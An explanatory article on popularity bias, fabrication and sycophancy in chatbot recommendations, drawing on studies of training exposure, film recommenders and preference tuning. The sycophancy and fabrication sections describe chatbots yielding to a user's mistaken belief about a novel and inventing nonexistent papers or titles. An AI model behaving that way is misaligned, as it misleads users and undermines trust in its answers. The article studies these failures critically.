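# Popularity bias, fabrication and sycophancy in chatbot recommendations

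## How a chatbot arrives at a recommendation

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what to read, buy, cite or install, and get back one name or a short list. Researchers have begun to measure three problems with these answers. Popularity bias means recommending well-known items more often than their fit to the request warrants. Fabrication means naming an item that does not exist, or giving false details about a real one. Sycophancy means favouring what the user believes or wants to hear over what is accurate or useful.

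A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A shop recommends from its stock, a search engine ranks pages that already exist, and a film site picks from its own catalogue. A chatbot without such a catalogue generates the names itself. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues call the result a "generated set" in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026). Nobody can inspect the list of candidates behind this set, and the set may change when the same person asks again.

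Suppose a reader wants a little-known novel about lighthouse keepers, published after 2010, and there are three candidates. M. L. Stedman's *The Light Between Oceans* (2012) is about an Australian lighthouse keeper and his wife, but it was a bestseller. Alison Moore's *The Lighthouse* (2012) follows a man on a walking holiday in Germany and is not about lighthouse keepers. Karen Jennings's *An Island*, from a small press, has an old lighthouse keeper as its main character. It fits best, although a place on the 2021 Booker Prize longlist made it better known.

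### From prompt to title

A model's ability to write about lighthouse novels comes first from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large corpus of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Stedman's novel had reviews, reading-group guides and a film, so its title presumably occurs in the corpus far more often than Jennings's does. The number of times a title occurs there is its training exposure, and models' judgements of fame appear to follow it. Most books belong to the long tail, the many items that are each mentioned rarely. The cutoff for the tail is a convention. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) puts every item with below-average frequency in its unpopular group.

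A model's output is less varied than its training data. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, gave three families of open models the first few tokens of passages from their own training data and compared the models' continuations with the originals. On a measure that roughly counts distinguishable continuations, the OLMo models' training text scored 339, while their own text scored 297 under free sampling and 219 when they always took the most likely token. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the task was very different from recommending a book, but the models' text was less varied than the training text in all three families.

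Developers then train the base model to act as an assistant, usually starting by having it imitate example answers. Next, preference tuning rewards answers that human raters, or models imitating them, prefer. This makes the chatbot more useful, but it may also favour the expected title, since raters tend to like familiar-sounding text. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through these stages, drawing 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. The finished assistant kept 34% of the base model's variety of meaning. In this model, imitating example answers accounted for more of the loss (38 percentage points) than preference tuning (23) or a last round of reinforcement learning (5).

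Some of that loss of variety is welcome, because wrong answers also add variety. The trade-off is clearer in story-writing, where the base model's 16 stories amounted to about seven distinct ones and the tuned model's to fewer than three. Yet a judging model preferred the tuned model's stories in more than 97% of comparisons. None of the 15 tasks was a request for a recommendation.

Many chatbots can also use retrieval, fetching web pages or database records and giving them to the model before it answers. ChatGPT searches automatically for some questions and not for others, so it might not search for the lighthouse request. When it does search, it typically rewrites the request. In an example from OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, "What are some good restaurants near me?" becomes "top restaurants San Francisco", which replaces "good" with "top". If a similar rewriting turned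 the lighthouse request into "best lighthouse keeper novels", the search would leave out the wish for something little-known. Retrieval can also help a little-known book. If the fetched pages included a review of *An Island*, the chatbot would be much more likely to recommend it, however rarely or often the title appeared in the training data.

The model finally produces a probability for each possible next token, and the software must choose one. Choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities beforehand. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the software raises each probability to the power 1/*t*, where *t* is the temperature, then divides by the total so that the results again add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Temperatures below 1 widen the most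 likely token's lead, and temperatures above 1 narrow it.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the three novels start at 60%, 25% and 15%, and treat each title as if it were one token.

| Novel | Temperature near 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Light Between Oceans* | 100% | 81% | 60% | 47% |
| *The Lighthouse* | 0% | 14% | 25% | 30% |
| *An Island* | 0% | 5% | 15% | 23% |

At a temperature near zero, a hundred readers who make the same request all receive Stedman's novel, even though the model gave it only a 60% chance. Raising the temperature to 2 makes *An Island* more likely, but it also makes *The Lighthouse* more likely, which doesn't match the requested subject, because temperature spreads the choice without regard to fit. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, still lists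 a higher temperature among the ways to get less popular items out of a model, along with the simpler method of asking for them in the prompt.

The details of a request do shift these probabilities, but often by too little to change the recommendation. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) looked at requests for car advice on Reddit and the cars that people there had suggested. In one experiment, the open model Llama-70B left 69 of those cars out of its own lists of candidates, even though adding the user's request had made the names of 28 of them more likely. The two measurements used somewhat different prompts, so the figure of 28 is rough. In the same way, the words "little-known" and "keepers" could raise the probability of *An Island* from 1% to 15% without getting it recommended.

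### Four failures

If the chatbot names *The Light Between Oceans*, the reader gets a famous novel that fits the request poorly. This is popularity bias if a better fit was available. For a reader who had asked only for a good novel about a lighthouse keeper, the same title might be the best answer. Counting how often a chatbot recommends famous items is therefore not enough to identify errors, because a famous pick is an error only when an available alternative fits the request better.

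Chatbots do not always favor the best-known brands. Malthouse and colleagues asked six models for brands in five product categories, with web search off, and found only a loose connection between a brand's prominence in the answers and its salience, a market-research score for how readily the brand comes to mind. Disney Cruise Line, with a salience of 111, almost never appeared, while Viking, with a salience of 70, did well. Wang and colleagues report that language models show weaker popularity bias than conventional recommender systems, although further training on recommendation data tends to strengthen it.

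A generic pick is the one everyone gets, which may not be the most famous. When asked for a cordless drill with no further details, the six models named DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi in all 240 lists. For hiking jackets, they leaned towards premium brands such as Patagonia and Arc'teryx and never mentioned L.L.Bean. Such agreement is not a fault when the request gives so little detail, but it becomes one when buyers describe different needs and still get the same brands.

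Chatbots can also recommend items that do not exist. A conventional recommender ranks items from a fixed pool, so it cannot name a book outside that pool. A language model writes a title token by token and can produce a plausible one such as *The Last Keeper of Skerrow Rock*, which was made up for this paragraph. Common ways of scoring models encourage this by rewarding a guess over an admission of not knowing. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered a request for marketing papers with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers for an article that does not exist. *EchoTrace* (2026) found that between 4% and 13% of the items in one language-model recommender's lists were not real. The lists were no more concentrated on popular items than the system's data, or slightly less, and the paper suggests that the invented items may have made them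 look more varied. Fabrication can therefore raise a system's variety score unless someone removes the invented items first.

The remaining failure is a recommendation skewed towards the user's opinion or a seller's interest. Suppose the reader adds, "I've heard Alison Moore's *The Lighthouse* is the great novel about keepers." A chatbot that would have named *An Island* now recommends Moore's book without mentioning that it isn't about keepers. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy, and this exchange meets them all: the user gives a cue, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer less truthful or less critical than it should have been.

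People often use "sycophancy" much more loosely, for any of these failures. Researchers also use it inconsistently. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring it, no systematic definition, and a blurred border with personalisation. In the strict sense, used from here on, sycophancy requires a cue from the user. A bestseller offered to a reader who asked for something little-known is therefore not sycophantic; if anything, it goes against the request. A sponsored pick is a conflict of interest and needs its own name, because a seller's payment is not a cue from the user. A chatbot that suggests sad novels to someone who likes them is making an appropriate recommendation.

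Ignorance can also look like sycophancy. A model might agree with the reader's mistake simply because it has no usable information about Moore's plot. To separate the two, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only where the model gives the right answer to a neutral version of the question. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) hypothesises that a remedy that reduces yielding under pressure may do nothing about missing knowledge, or may even make errors caused by missing knowledge more common.

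### Three tests of a good pick

A good pick exists, meets the stated conditions, and answers this request and not merely any similar one.

Existence is the easiest property to check, given a complete catalogue such as library records for books or a registry for software packages. The author and date must also match. A developer with a catalogue can also restrict the model to existing items as it writes. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) describes a method that stores every valid item name in a branching tree. Once the model starts a name, the software allows only tokens that continue towards a real entry. The method does not guarantee relevance or diversity, according to the paper, and it would allow *The Lighthouse*.

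Checking the conditions requires facts about the item and a faithful reading of the request. A publication date is easy to find, but checking "about lighthouse keepers" requires a plot summary, and checking "little-known" requires sales or ratings figures and a cutoff. Even for cars, whose specifications are public, the available facts are often not enough. Hallak and colleagues checked 3,129 answers from seven models to requests that specified a drivetrain or a transmission. They confirmed that 34 answers conflicted with the request and 356 met it. They could not settle most of the other 2,739, which made up nearly nine in ten answers, often because an answer did not identify an exact version of the car. The 34 conflicts are therefore a minimum, and the audit gives little indication of how often chatbots break conditions overall.

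A single answer cannot show whether a chatbot's pick responds to the particular request. Testing this requires repeated answers to several versions of the request, along with a list of plausible alternatives that does not come from the model itself. Malthouse and colleagues did this for two brands that never appeared when the prompt named only the product category. When prompts described a buyer's situation and needs, Craftsman drills appeared in 35.4% of lists and L.L.Bean jackets in 5.4%. When prompts borrowed phrases from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. The models could produce both names, so missing knowledge cannot explain the earlier absences. But they often omitted the brands when given an ordinary description of what a buyer wanted.

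Comparing a model's recommendations with and without the user's request can give misleading evidence that the model uses the request. Hallak and colleagues gave four models a choice of five products, one of which a forum member had suggested in reply to the request. They asked for either the best product in general or the best for that user. Including the request raised agreement with the forum in all 20 combinations of model and subject area. But the other four products were popular ones chosen as decoys, and the forum's suggestion was often the least popular of the five. A rule that always picked the least popular product, without using the request, scored higher than every model. A fair test needs decoys about as obscure as the forum's suggestion.

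## Famous names in the training data, and film recommendations

The usual explanation of popularity bias is that a model more easily produces names that occur often in its pretraining text, so the chatbot recommends them. This requires both that exposure predicts which names a model identifies as famous and that models favor famous films when they make recommendations. Researchers have tested the first condition and, in separate experiments, measured the fame of the films that models recommend.

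### Counting names in 7.4 trillion tokens

Most developers keep their pretraining text private, so outsiders cannot count how often a name occurs in it and use proxies instead, such as a paper's citation count. The OLMo models are an exception, because anyone can download their training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of that text to test whether a model's judgments of fame follow the number of mentions in it or popularity in the outside world.

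They drew 5,000 names at random for each of five types (people, places, organisations, works of art and products) from Wikidata, a public database of facts about named things. Wikidata also lists aliases, some too ambiguous to count, such as "us" for the United States, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 filter those out. Comparing every pair among the original names would have taken about 750 million prompts, so they ranked the names of each type by exposure and kept only the 200 lowest and the 200 highest. This left 2,000 names in all and reduced the number of prompts to 4.8 million.

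The researchers measured each name's popularity outside the training data by counting views of its Wikipedia page from July 2015 to the end of 2024, when the training text stops. They then questioned two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in two ways. They asked for a popularity score between 0 and 1,000 and averaged three answers. They also asked which of two names was more popular and took the majority of three answers. To turn these pairwise results into a single ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors. It gives each name a strength *s*, sets the chance that name *i* beats name *j* at *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ), and finds the strengths that best fit the results.

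The study compares two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when the orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For *n* names without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a name's positions in the two rankings. Suppose the three lighthouse novels, ranked by exposure, are Stedman's, Moore's and Jennings's, and a model swaps the last two. The differences are 0, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. Because ρ depends only on positions, it would be the same whether Stedman's title occurred twice as often as Moore's or a thousand times as often.

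The table gives each ranking's correlation with exposure, averaged over the five types.

| Ranking compared with exposure | All names | 200 rarest per type | 200 most frequent per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B model, pairs | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, pairs | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

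The larger model's pairwise judgements came closest to the exposure ranking in every column. Across all names, the correlation was highest for places (0.857) and lowest for products (0.722). Among the rarest names, however, it was higher for products (0.481) than for people (0.137).

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia page views. Their results cannot establish this, because the paper reports only correlations with exposure and not the correlation between the judgements and page views. If two rankings correlate with a third at *a* and *b*, their correlation with each other must lie within √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) of *ab*. For the 32B model, the published values of 0.795 and 0.755 allow anything from about 0.20 to almost 1, so its judgements may follow page views more closely than exposure. (These limits are approximate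 because the inputs are averages over five types.) For the rarest names, almost any correlation is possible, from about −0.92 to 0.98.

The choice of names also raises the figures in the first column considerably. Dropping the 4,600 names in the middle of each type leaves two groups far apart in frequency. A ranking that put every frequent name above every rare one, but shuffled the names within each group at random, would still reach a correlation of about 0.75. So 0.795 mostly shows that the model can tell a famous name from an obscure one. The moderate figures of 0.308 and 0.509 better indicate how well it orders names of similar fame. The researchers take the 0.101 for rare names as a sign that page views are unreliable for such names. But the exposure counts could be just as unreliable there, since a few stray mentions can reorder names that hardly ever occur.

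Famous people get more press coverage, more Wikipedia readers and more mentions in the training text, so it is hard to tell whether the mentions themselves affect a model's judgements of fame. To isolate their effect, researchers would have to add or remove mentions, retrain the model and repeat the questions. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) comes a little closer by following a model through pretraining. The model was more likely to recall facts that occurred often, and this link appeared early and grew stronger as training went on. The timing fits a causal role for repetition, but the experiment tested factual recall, not judgements of fame.

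### Knowing a name and recommending it

Even if exposure shapes a model's popularity judgments, that alone would not explain a poor recommendation. The task in the OLMo prompts was to pick the more popular of two names, so the famous one was the right answer. A bookseller who knows which lighthouse novel sold the most copies may still recommend a different one. A chatbot needs information about popularity to answer a request for something little-known.

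*Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) provides evidence closer to recommendation by comparing how well models judged shoppers' preferences with how often the product names occurred in Dolma, an open corpus of 3.1 trillion tokens. The models generally did better in product categories where the names were more frequent. But the comparison covers only four categories (books, clothing, electronics and kitchen goods), and Dolma was a substitute for the models' own training text. Judging familiar products more accurately is also different from favouring them, since a model could correctly predict that a famous kettle wouldn't suit a buyer.

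### Language models against ordinary film recommenders

A more direct approach is to ask a model for recommendations and then look up how popular they are. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, did this with films, using 10 million ratings that 72,000 people had given to 10,000 films on the website MovieLens. They showed a model the list of films a person had watched and asked for ten that the person hadn't seen, all released in 2008 or earlier. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early versions of Claude, all long since superseded.

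The main comparison was with two systems that use collaborative filtering, which finds patterns in many people's viewing records. One found the 30 users most similar to the person and drew on what they had watched. The other looked for films similar to those the person had seen, judging similarity by who watched them. Such systems also favour popular films, because those films leave more records to learn from. When a system recommends a popular film, more people watch it, which makes the next round of training data even more lopsided.

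For each person, Lichtenberg and colleagues compared the popularity of the recommended films with that of the films the person had already watched. They averaged the logarithm of each film's number of ratings over the recommendations, then subtracted the same average for the person's history. A result of zero means the recommendations are as popular as what the person normally watches, and a positive result means they are more popular.

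The logarithm matters because a few blockbusters receive a huge share of all ratings and can dominate an ordinary average. Suppose someone has watched two films, one with 100 ratings and one with 10,000, and a system recommends two films with 2,000 each. The ordinary average for the watched films is 5,050 ratings, so the recommendations are 60% less popular by that measure. Averaging the logarithms gives the watched films a typical value of 1,000 ratings, which makes the recommendations twice as popular.

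The next table shows the results. The third column converts the bias score into a ratio, assuming the score uses natural logarithms, as the size of the scores suggests. The hit rate is the share of people whose ten recommendations included a film they had watched but the researchers had held back.

| Recommender | Popularity bias | Typical number of ratings, relative to the person's history | Hit rate |
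|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most popular films | 1.455 | 4.3 times | 1.4% |
| Similar films | 0.957 | 2.6 times | 28.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.682 | 2.0 times | 6.7% |
| Similar users | 0.630 | 1.9 times | 41.1% |
| Claude 1 | 0.565 | 1.8 times | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.392 | 1.5 times | 8.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.377 | 1.5 times | 5.4% |
| Random films | −4.020 | 0.02 times | 0.1% |

All four language models were biased towards popular films, but three of them less so than either collaborative system. This is evidence against the idea that training a model on the whole internet must give it an unusually strong bias towards blockbusters. The weaker bias does not make the models good recommenders, since the similar-users system recommended a held-back film to five times as many people as GPT-4 did. However, that system had everyone else's viewing records too, while GPT-4 had only one person's.

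The researchers also tried to correct the bias through the prompt. When they told the models to match the popularity of the films in the person's history, Claude 2.1's score fell from 0.377 to 0.181, but GPT-4's fell only from 0.392 to 0.341. Asking for "indie, niche, or less well-known movies" overcorrected the bias. GPT-4's score dropped to −0.972, meaning its films were far more obscure than what people normally watched, and its hit rate fell from 8.1% to 0.5%. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because a suitable niche film missing from the MovieLens catalogue could not count as a hit. GPT-3.5 named more than three films per list that the researchers could not match to the catalogue or that broke the instructions.

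The survey by Wang and colleagues reports weaker popularity bias in untuned language models and cites only this experiment for the comparison. The survey also cites a news test in which models clearly favoured popular publishers.

Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, widened the comparison to books and music. The recommendations are older than the paper's date suggests, since *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Recommender System* (2023) gives the same numbers of different items recommended, 1,004 for GPT-4 and 853 for GPT-3.5. Di Palma and colleagues averaged the number of recorded interactions, such as ratings, across the recommended items. The table compares GPT-4 with the most accurate collaborative system and the most accurate system based on item features such as genre or author.

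| Average popularity of the top ten | GPT-4 | Best collaborative system | Best feature-based system | Most popular items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 40 | 44 | 7 | 138 |
| Music | 102 | 153 | 135 | 348 |
| Films | 96 | 100 | 127 | 182 |
| Films, users with at most ten interactions | 103 | 65 | 91 | 198 |

For music, GPT-4 recommended less popular items than both the collaborative system and the feature-based one. For books, its recommendations were roughly as popular as the collaborative system's and far more popular than the feature-based system's. GPT-4 was also the most accurate of the three on books, so the feature-based system's more obscure titles were not better matches.

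The last row matters most for chatbots, which often know little about the person asking. For users with so little history, GPT-4 chose more popular films than either rival. This would make sense if a model recommends famous titles when it has no better information, but the evidence is very thin. The published shares for this group are all multiples of 1/130, so it apparently consisted of 13 people with ten recommendations each.

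Another problem with any test on MovieLens is that the models may have seen the data. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) describes earlier work which found that OpenAI and Llama models had memorised parts of MovieLens-1M, a related dataset, and that the models that had memorised more of it also made better recommendations. Di Palma and colleagues quote memorisation rates of about 81% for GPT-4 and 13% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A correct film recommendation could therefore come partly from recalling the dataset. How this affects the popularity of the recommended films is unclear.

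### Popular compared with what?

In Lichtenberg and colleagues' figures, GPT-4's recommendations were extremely biased toward popular films, somewhat biased or less biased than normal, depending on the baseline. The recommended films typically had about 80 times as many ratings as random picks from the catalogue, about one and a half times as many as films the person had already watched, and about a fifth fewer than the similar-users system's choices.

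Each comparison suits a different purpose. A film-maker whose work nobody sees will care about the comparison with the catalogue, because a system that matches people's viewing habits exactly still leaves most films almost invisible. Someone who keeps getting blockbusters after years of watching small films will care about the comparison with their own history. A company deciding whether to replace its recommender needs the comparison with that recommender, though a new system can be less biased than the old one and still be biased.

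A person's history is also an imperfect standard, because earlier recommendations and advertising helped to shape it. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) separates two sources of popularity bias: data in which a few items already account for most of the activity, and a recommender that increases those items' share even further. A score of zero against people's histories rules out only the second source, so the recommendations still reproduce the imbalance in the histories.

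None of these baselines involves a request. Somebody who mostly watches blockbusters may want an obscure film tonight, and recommendations that match their history would then be wrong. Lichtenberg and colleagues leave testing recommendations against requests to future work, since it needs requests with known right answers. They suggest starting with simple, checkable conditions, such as a film's director, genre or year. Researchers could also connect the two halves of the exposure argument by giving an OLMo model requests that several films fit equally well and checking whether it picks the one mentioned most in its training text.

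### After training on viewing records

Companies that build recommenders from language models often fine-tune the models, meaning they train them further, on company records of who watched or bought what. The evidence of popularity bias is stronger in these systems. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised LLM Recommenders via Flow-guided Tuning*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on Amazon reviews of CDs and video games and sorted the products into five groups by popularity. The most popular group made up a larger share of the model's top-five recommendations than of the customers' histories. Raising the temperature from 1 to as much as 2 reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

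This kind of fine-tuning rewards the model for predicting the next title in each customer's history, which is most often a popular one. Gao and colleagues say this objective makes the model overfit the dominant patterns in the data. Software that always picks the highest-scoring titles could make the bias toward popular titles worse, just as a temperature near zero gave every reader Stedman's novel.

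In another experiment, Gao and colleagues gave the model no viewing history and asked it for a film. Before fine-tuning, the model kept returning to a few particular titles. Afterwards it covered more of the catalogue but leaned heavily towards popular films. They measured the overall mismatch with the viewing data using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With 1,500 films and a somewhat larger model, the divergence was 0.513 before fine-tuning and 0.184 after. The untuned model was therefore further from what people watched, even though fine-tuning produced the tilt towards popular films. The untuned model's fault was closer to the generic pick, the same few titles for everyone, than to popularity bias.

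Two other training methods that developers use for preference tuning did worse than plain fine-tuning, with divergences of 0.449 and 0.341. Gao and colleagues set up one to prefer the more-watched of two films and the other to reward films by how often people had watched them. Neither used human ratings, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of such ratings.

Their remedy, called Flower, trains the model to produce each title about as often as it occurs in the data, and brought the divergence down to 0.047. It arranges the valid titles in a branching tree. After the words "Back to", for example, the next word might lead to *Back to School*, *Back to Life* or one of the *Back to the Future* films. Flower adds up how often people watched the films on each branch and sets the target probability of each next word accordingly. In the full version, a second model adjusts these targets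 to the individual user, because matching the overall frequencies alone would give everybody the same mix.

Making recommendations less popular does not necessarily make them better. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) gives the example of a MovieLens user whose next film was *The Omen*, which counts as unpopular in that dataset. An ordinary fine-tuned model recommended *Superman III*, a popular film. A method meant to reduce popularity bias recommended *Til There Was You*, which is unpopular but also wrong. The paper's own method recommended *The Omen*. A measure that counted only popular titles would have given both methods the same score.

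### Titles that are easy to finish

Some of the apparent preference for famous items may come from how software scores titles. A language model's probability for a title is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token can only lower the product, so short titles have an advantage. A common correction uses a per-token average instead, but this can favor long titles.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-token title has token probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. A five-token title has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, followed by three tokens that are certain because no other title in the catalogue starts with the same two tokens. The short title scores higher if the probabilities are multiplied, 0.10 to 0.05. The long title scores higher if they are averaged per token with a geometric mean, 0.55 to 0.32. The three certain tokens decide that result, though they carry no information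 about what the user wants. Wang and colleagues' survey lists this as "amplification bias", a tilt towards items with many high-probability tokens.

*LBR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in recommenders that choose from a fixed catalogue of Amazon products. Without a correction, the systems recommended too many products with short titles. With the usual correction, they recommended too many with long titles. The researchers checked the popularity of products in each length group and concluded that it did not explain the pattern. Their remedy measures a title's length by the choices the model has while writing it, counted as yes-or-no decisions. A token with eight valid options counts as three decisions, and a token with only one option counts as none. Combined with a second correction for the extra attention that long titles in the user's history receive, this improved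 a standard measure of ranking accuracy by about 17% on average.

A chatbot that writes freely has no catalogue to make the end of a title certain, but frequent exposure to a title in training may have a similar effect. A model trained on thousands of mentions of Stedman's novel will presumably follow "The Light Between" with "Oceans" almost every time, but it may produce the wrong words partway through a title it has rarely seen. Li and colleagues warn that the scoring in catalogue-based systems could also change what sellers do, since a preference for short titles gives them a reason to shorten their products' names.

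## One joke, one US state: how tuning on human ratings narrows the answer

California presumably occurs in web text far more often than Delaware, so exposure in pretraining can explain why a model asked for a US state favours California, but not why it gives hardly any other answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet 500 times each to name a state. The answers were concentrated in a few states, such as California and Texas, much more heavily than mentions of states are in a public collection of about 900 million web documents. In another example, five requests for a joke about cars all produced the same one, in which a car gets a flat tyre by running over a fork in the road.

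Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, after the mode, the most common value in a set of data. It is an extreme form of the generic pick, since dozens of other answers would do equally well. Zhang and colleagues trace much of it to the people whose ratings guide preference tuning. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and tend to believe what is easy to read. Raters may therefore prefer familiar-sounding text even when it is no more correct, a tendency called typicality bias.

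### A test with equally correct answers

To test for this bias while holding correctness constant, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset that scores answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The researchers measured familiarity as the average log-probability a base model assigns to an answer's tokens, which is higher when the wording is more predictable. They then used a Bradley–Terry model to test whether the more predictable answer also tended to get the higher helpfulness score.

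The fitted weight, α, would be zero if familiarity made no difference. It was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An advantage of one standard deviation in predictability multiplied the odds of the higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness gave slightly lower weights of 0.46 and 0.49.

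They also looked at four other preference datasets, where the preferred answer was the more predictable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. That comparison is weaker because it did not hold correctness constant, and GPT-4 rather than people supplied the ratings in one dataset.

Even the HelpSteer result does not prove that the raters made a mistake. One of two equally correct answers may be clearer or better organised, and clear prose is probably also more predictable, so part of α may reflect real quality. The preference is also fairly mild, so it is surprising that it could lead to the same joke five times in a row.

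### How a mild preference becomes a single answer

Zhang and colleagues explain the narrowing by assuming that the reward for an answer in preference tuning is *r* = *u* + α log *p*, where *u* is the answer's real usefulness, *p* is the base model's probability for it and α is positive. Of two equally useful answers, the more predictable one therefore earns the higher reward.

Tuning looks for the *q* with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(*q*/*p*) over the tuned model's answers. The result follows in four steps:

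1. At the best *q*, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. For this to hold, *r* − β log(*q*/*p*) must have the same value for every answer.
2. Solving for *q* shows that it is proportional to *p* × e^(*r*/β).
3. Replacing *r* with *u* + α log *p* turns this into *p*^(1 + α/β) × e^(*u*/β).
4. If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Their probabilities are then proportional to *p*^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

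Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which raises the probability of the most likely answer and lowers that of the least likely. This is the temperature formula again, with 1/γ as the temperature, but training has built the setting into the model.

Suppose a base model chooses among three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. When γ is 2, squaring these shares gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each square by their total of 0.38 gives the new shares.

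| | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 50% | 66% | 92% |
| Joke B | 30% | 24% | 7% |
| Joke C | 20% | 11% | 1% |
| Chance that two people get the same joke | 38% | 50% | 85% |

These values of γ are only illustrative. An α of 0.57 would give a γ of 2 if β were also 0.57, and a γ of 5 if β were about 0.14. But the fitted α must be converted before it is used in the formula, because the HelpSteer test used the average log-probability per token and the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

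The third step also applies when the answers are not equally good. For joke C to become more likely than joke A, its advantage in usefulness must exceed (α + β) × log(50/20). Without typicality bias, the threshold would be β × log(50/20). The less familiar joke therefore needs twice the advantage when γ is 2, and five times when γ is 5. *An Island* could likewise fit a reader's request better than Stedman's bestseller and still be recommended less often, if the base model gave the bestseller a high enough probability by comparison. Preference tuning would then strengthen whatever popularity bias the model had learned in pretraining.

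But typicality bias cannot explain all of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues had Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, write poems at successive stages of its training, and scored how much the poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. Training it to imitate example answers, which involves no preference ratings, reduced the score to 20.8%, and preference tuning then reduced it to 10.8%. The larger drop therefore came before preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues found the same order in Olmo 3.

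### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. Software can then pick one at random according to those probabilities, or the user can read all five.

They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. It gives a stock joke when asked for one joke, and a stock distribution when asked for a set of jokes with probabilities. That distribution may resemble the one the base model learned. Their proof shows only that this can happen, because it requires the stated probabilities to be close to the base model's.

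In poems, stories and jokes, the method raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary prompting. Human raters also scored pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the scores rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. The larger models gained more than the smaller ones. Accuracy on 300 factual questions hardly changed, at 31% with ordinary prompting and 33% with the new method.

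Much of the improvement comes from just asking for several answers. Pairs of jokes from a list without probabilities already scored 2.93. The next table shows averages for 40 questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state. Each method produced 100 answers per question.

| Request | Valid answers covered | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 10% | 100% |
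| Lists of 20 | 64% | 96% |
| Lists of 20 with probabilities | 67% | 96% |

Part of the jump from 10% to 64% occurs because a list of 20 without repeats has to contain 20 different items. The probabilities added three percentage points. They mattered more for poems, where the human raters gave a plain list only 2.07.

A plain list of all 50 US states treats them as equally likely, but the models stated higher probabilities for states that occurred more often in the web documents. The divergence from those web frequencies was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for the plain list.

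This only partly helps someone who wants a recommendation. People would get a mix of answers instead of the same famous one, but probabilities that follow web frequency still put California first, and for novels they would presumably put the bestseller first. A user can also ask only for answers with a probability below, say, 10%, which increased variety further in the experiments. Like raising the temperature, though, this doesn't take into account how well an answer suits the user.

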